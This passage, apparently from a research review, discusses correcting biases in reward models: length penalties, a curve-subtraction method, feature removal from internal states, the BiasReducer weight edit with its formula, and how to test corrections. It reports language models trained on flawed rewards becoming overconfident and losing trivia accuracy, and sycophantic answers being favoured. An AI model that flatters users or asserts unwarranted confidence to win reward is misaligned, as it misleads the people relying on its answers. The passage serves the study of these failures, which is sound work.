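- average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended
- the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84
- accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%
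- accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

The model's confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. This damage came from the length penalty, which was meant to correct a style bias but made the model more assertive. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because caveats take up space.

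The result comes from one small model, and there may have been little bias for the penalty to correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) indicates that the developers of this family of reward models had already trained them to avoid length bias. The experiment is still a good reason to measure the bias before adding a penalty.

Penalising length could also favour sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers to people who had described a conflict and whom other readers considered at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the study's training experiment, however, sycophancy did not clearly change.

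More refined corrections can fail in less obvious ways. One published method fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues retested it, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of general prompts. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this bias was larger than the original one. On maths problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers. Choosing answers with the corrected rewards improved results in two cases on the general prompts and worsened them in two others. It also lowered maths accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

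*One Bias After Another* removes features such as length, answer position, uncertainty and confidence from a reward model's internal state. When Lamparth and colleagues retested its method, it improved results for four of five reward models and worsened them for the fifth. Removing the uncertainty feature needs particular care, because a hedge may reflect real doubt.

### BiasReducer

Liu and colleagues also edit the reward model, but choose the edits to suit each dataset. In its last step, a typical reward model multiplies each number in an internal list by a weight and adds up the results. Their method, BiasReducer, changes only these weights. It covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

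For each feature, the researchers use ordinary answers, and in most cases rewrites too, to find the direction C in which h changes as the feature increases. They then edit the weights:

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With λ = 1, the reward no longer rises or falls in step with the measured feature. With λ = 0.5, the edit goes halfway, and with λ above 1, it turns a preference for the feature into a penalty. The researchers choose the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two percentage points. Given the answers in a new dataset, but not the labels, a program ranks the features by how much they influence the scores there and applies up to four edits.

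Accuracy rose by 8.3 points on the hard RM-Bench pairs, 18.0 on the Arena pairs and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. The gains carried over to training. One model's answers had grown to 331 words under the original reward. Under the edited reward they were 285 words, and the model's quality score was 4.53 instead of 4.29. The second model's answers were 291 words instead of 318, with no change in quality. Both models also became less sycophantic.

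The 18-point gain needs careful interpretation because the Arena test contains only pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A program that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%. On one reward model, an edit with λ = 1 raised accuracy on this test by 4.0 points, while the λ that the researchers' rule selected raised it by 16.4. For that model, the length edit overcorrected on the Arena pairs and penalized longer answers. The hard RM-Bench pairs also favor shorter answers.

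Neither test includes pairs in which the longer or better-organised answer should win. Only the two-point limit protects those answers, and it applies to ordinary pairs as a whole. A dataset of medical instructions, where a clear table of doses is a real advantage, could lose much more than two points.

The AI judge in the training experiments also assessed unsupported confidence, but the published tables include its results only for quality, verbosity and sycophancy. Confidence rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, so it would be useful to know whether it also rose here.

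None of these methods corrects for dialect. Reward models score African American English inconsistently, so it is unclear which direction a correction should take.

### Checking a correction

Most developers test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't establish whether the correction worked, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward can improve one language model and damage another, because the two models write different answers when optimized for it. One model might shorten its answers by cutting repetition and another by cutting caveats, and a benchmark of older answers contains neither kind of shortened answer.

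A review of 30 published works on correcting preference learning found none that reported enough to show it had removed a bias without strengthening another. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, including two that failed in the researchers' own retests. Twelve reported better results from the language model but didn't track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The other 13 didn't measure the effect on the language model's quality.

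The proposed remedy is to use the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run, starting from at least two different language models, and to compare the results with those from the uncorrected reward. The comparison should cover length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. A project that collects its own labels can measure correctness with the questions from the rater test that have an answer key. These should include some where the more polished answer is correct, because otherwise a correction that simply penalises polish would score well.
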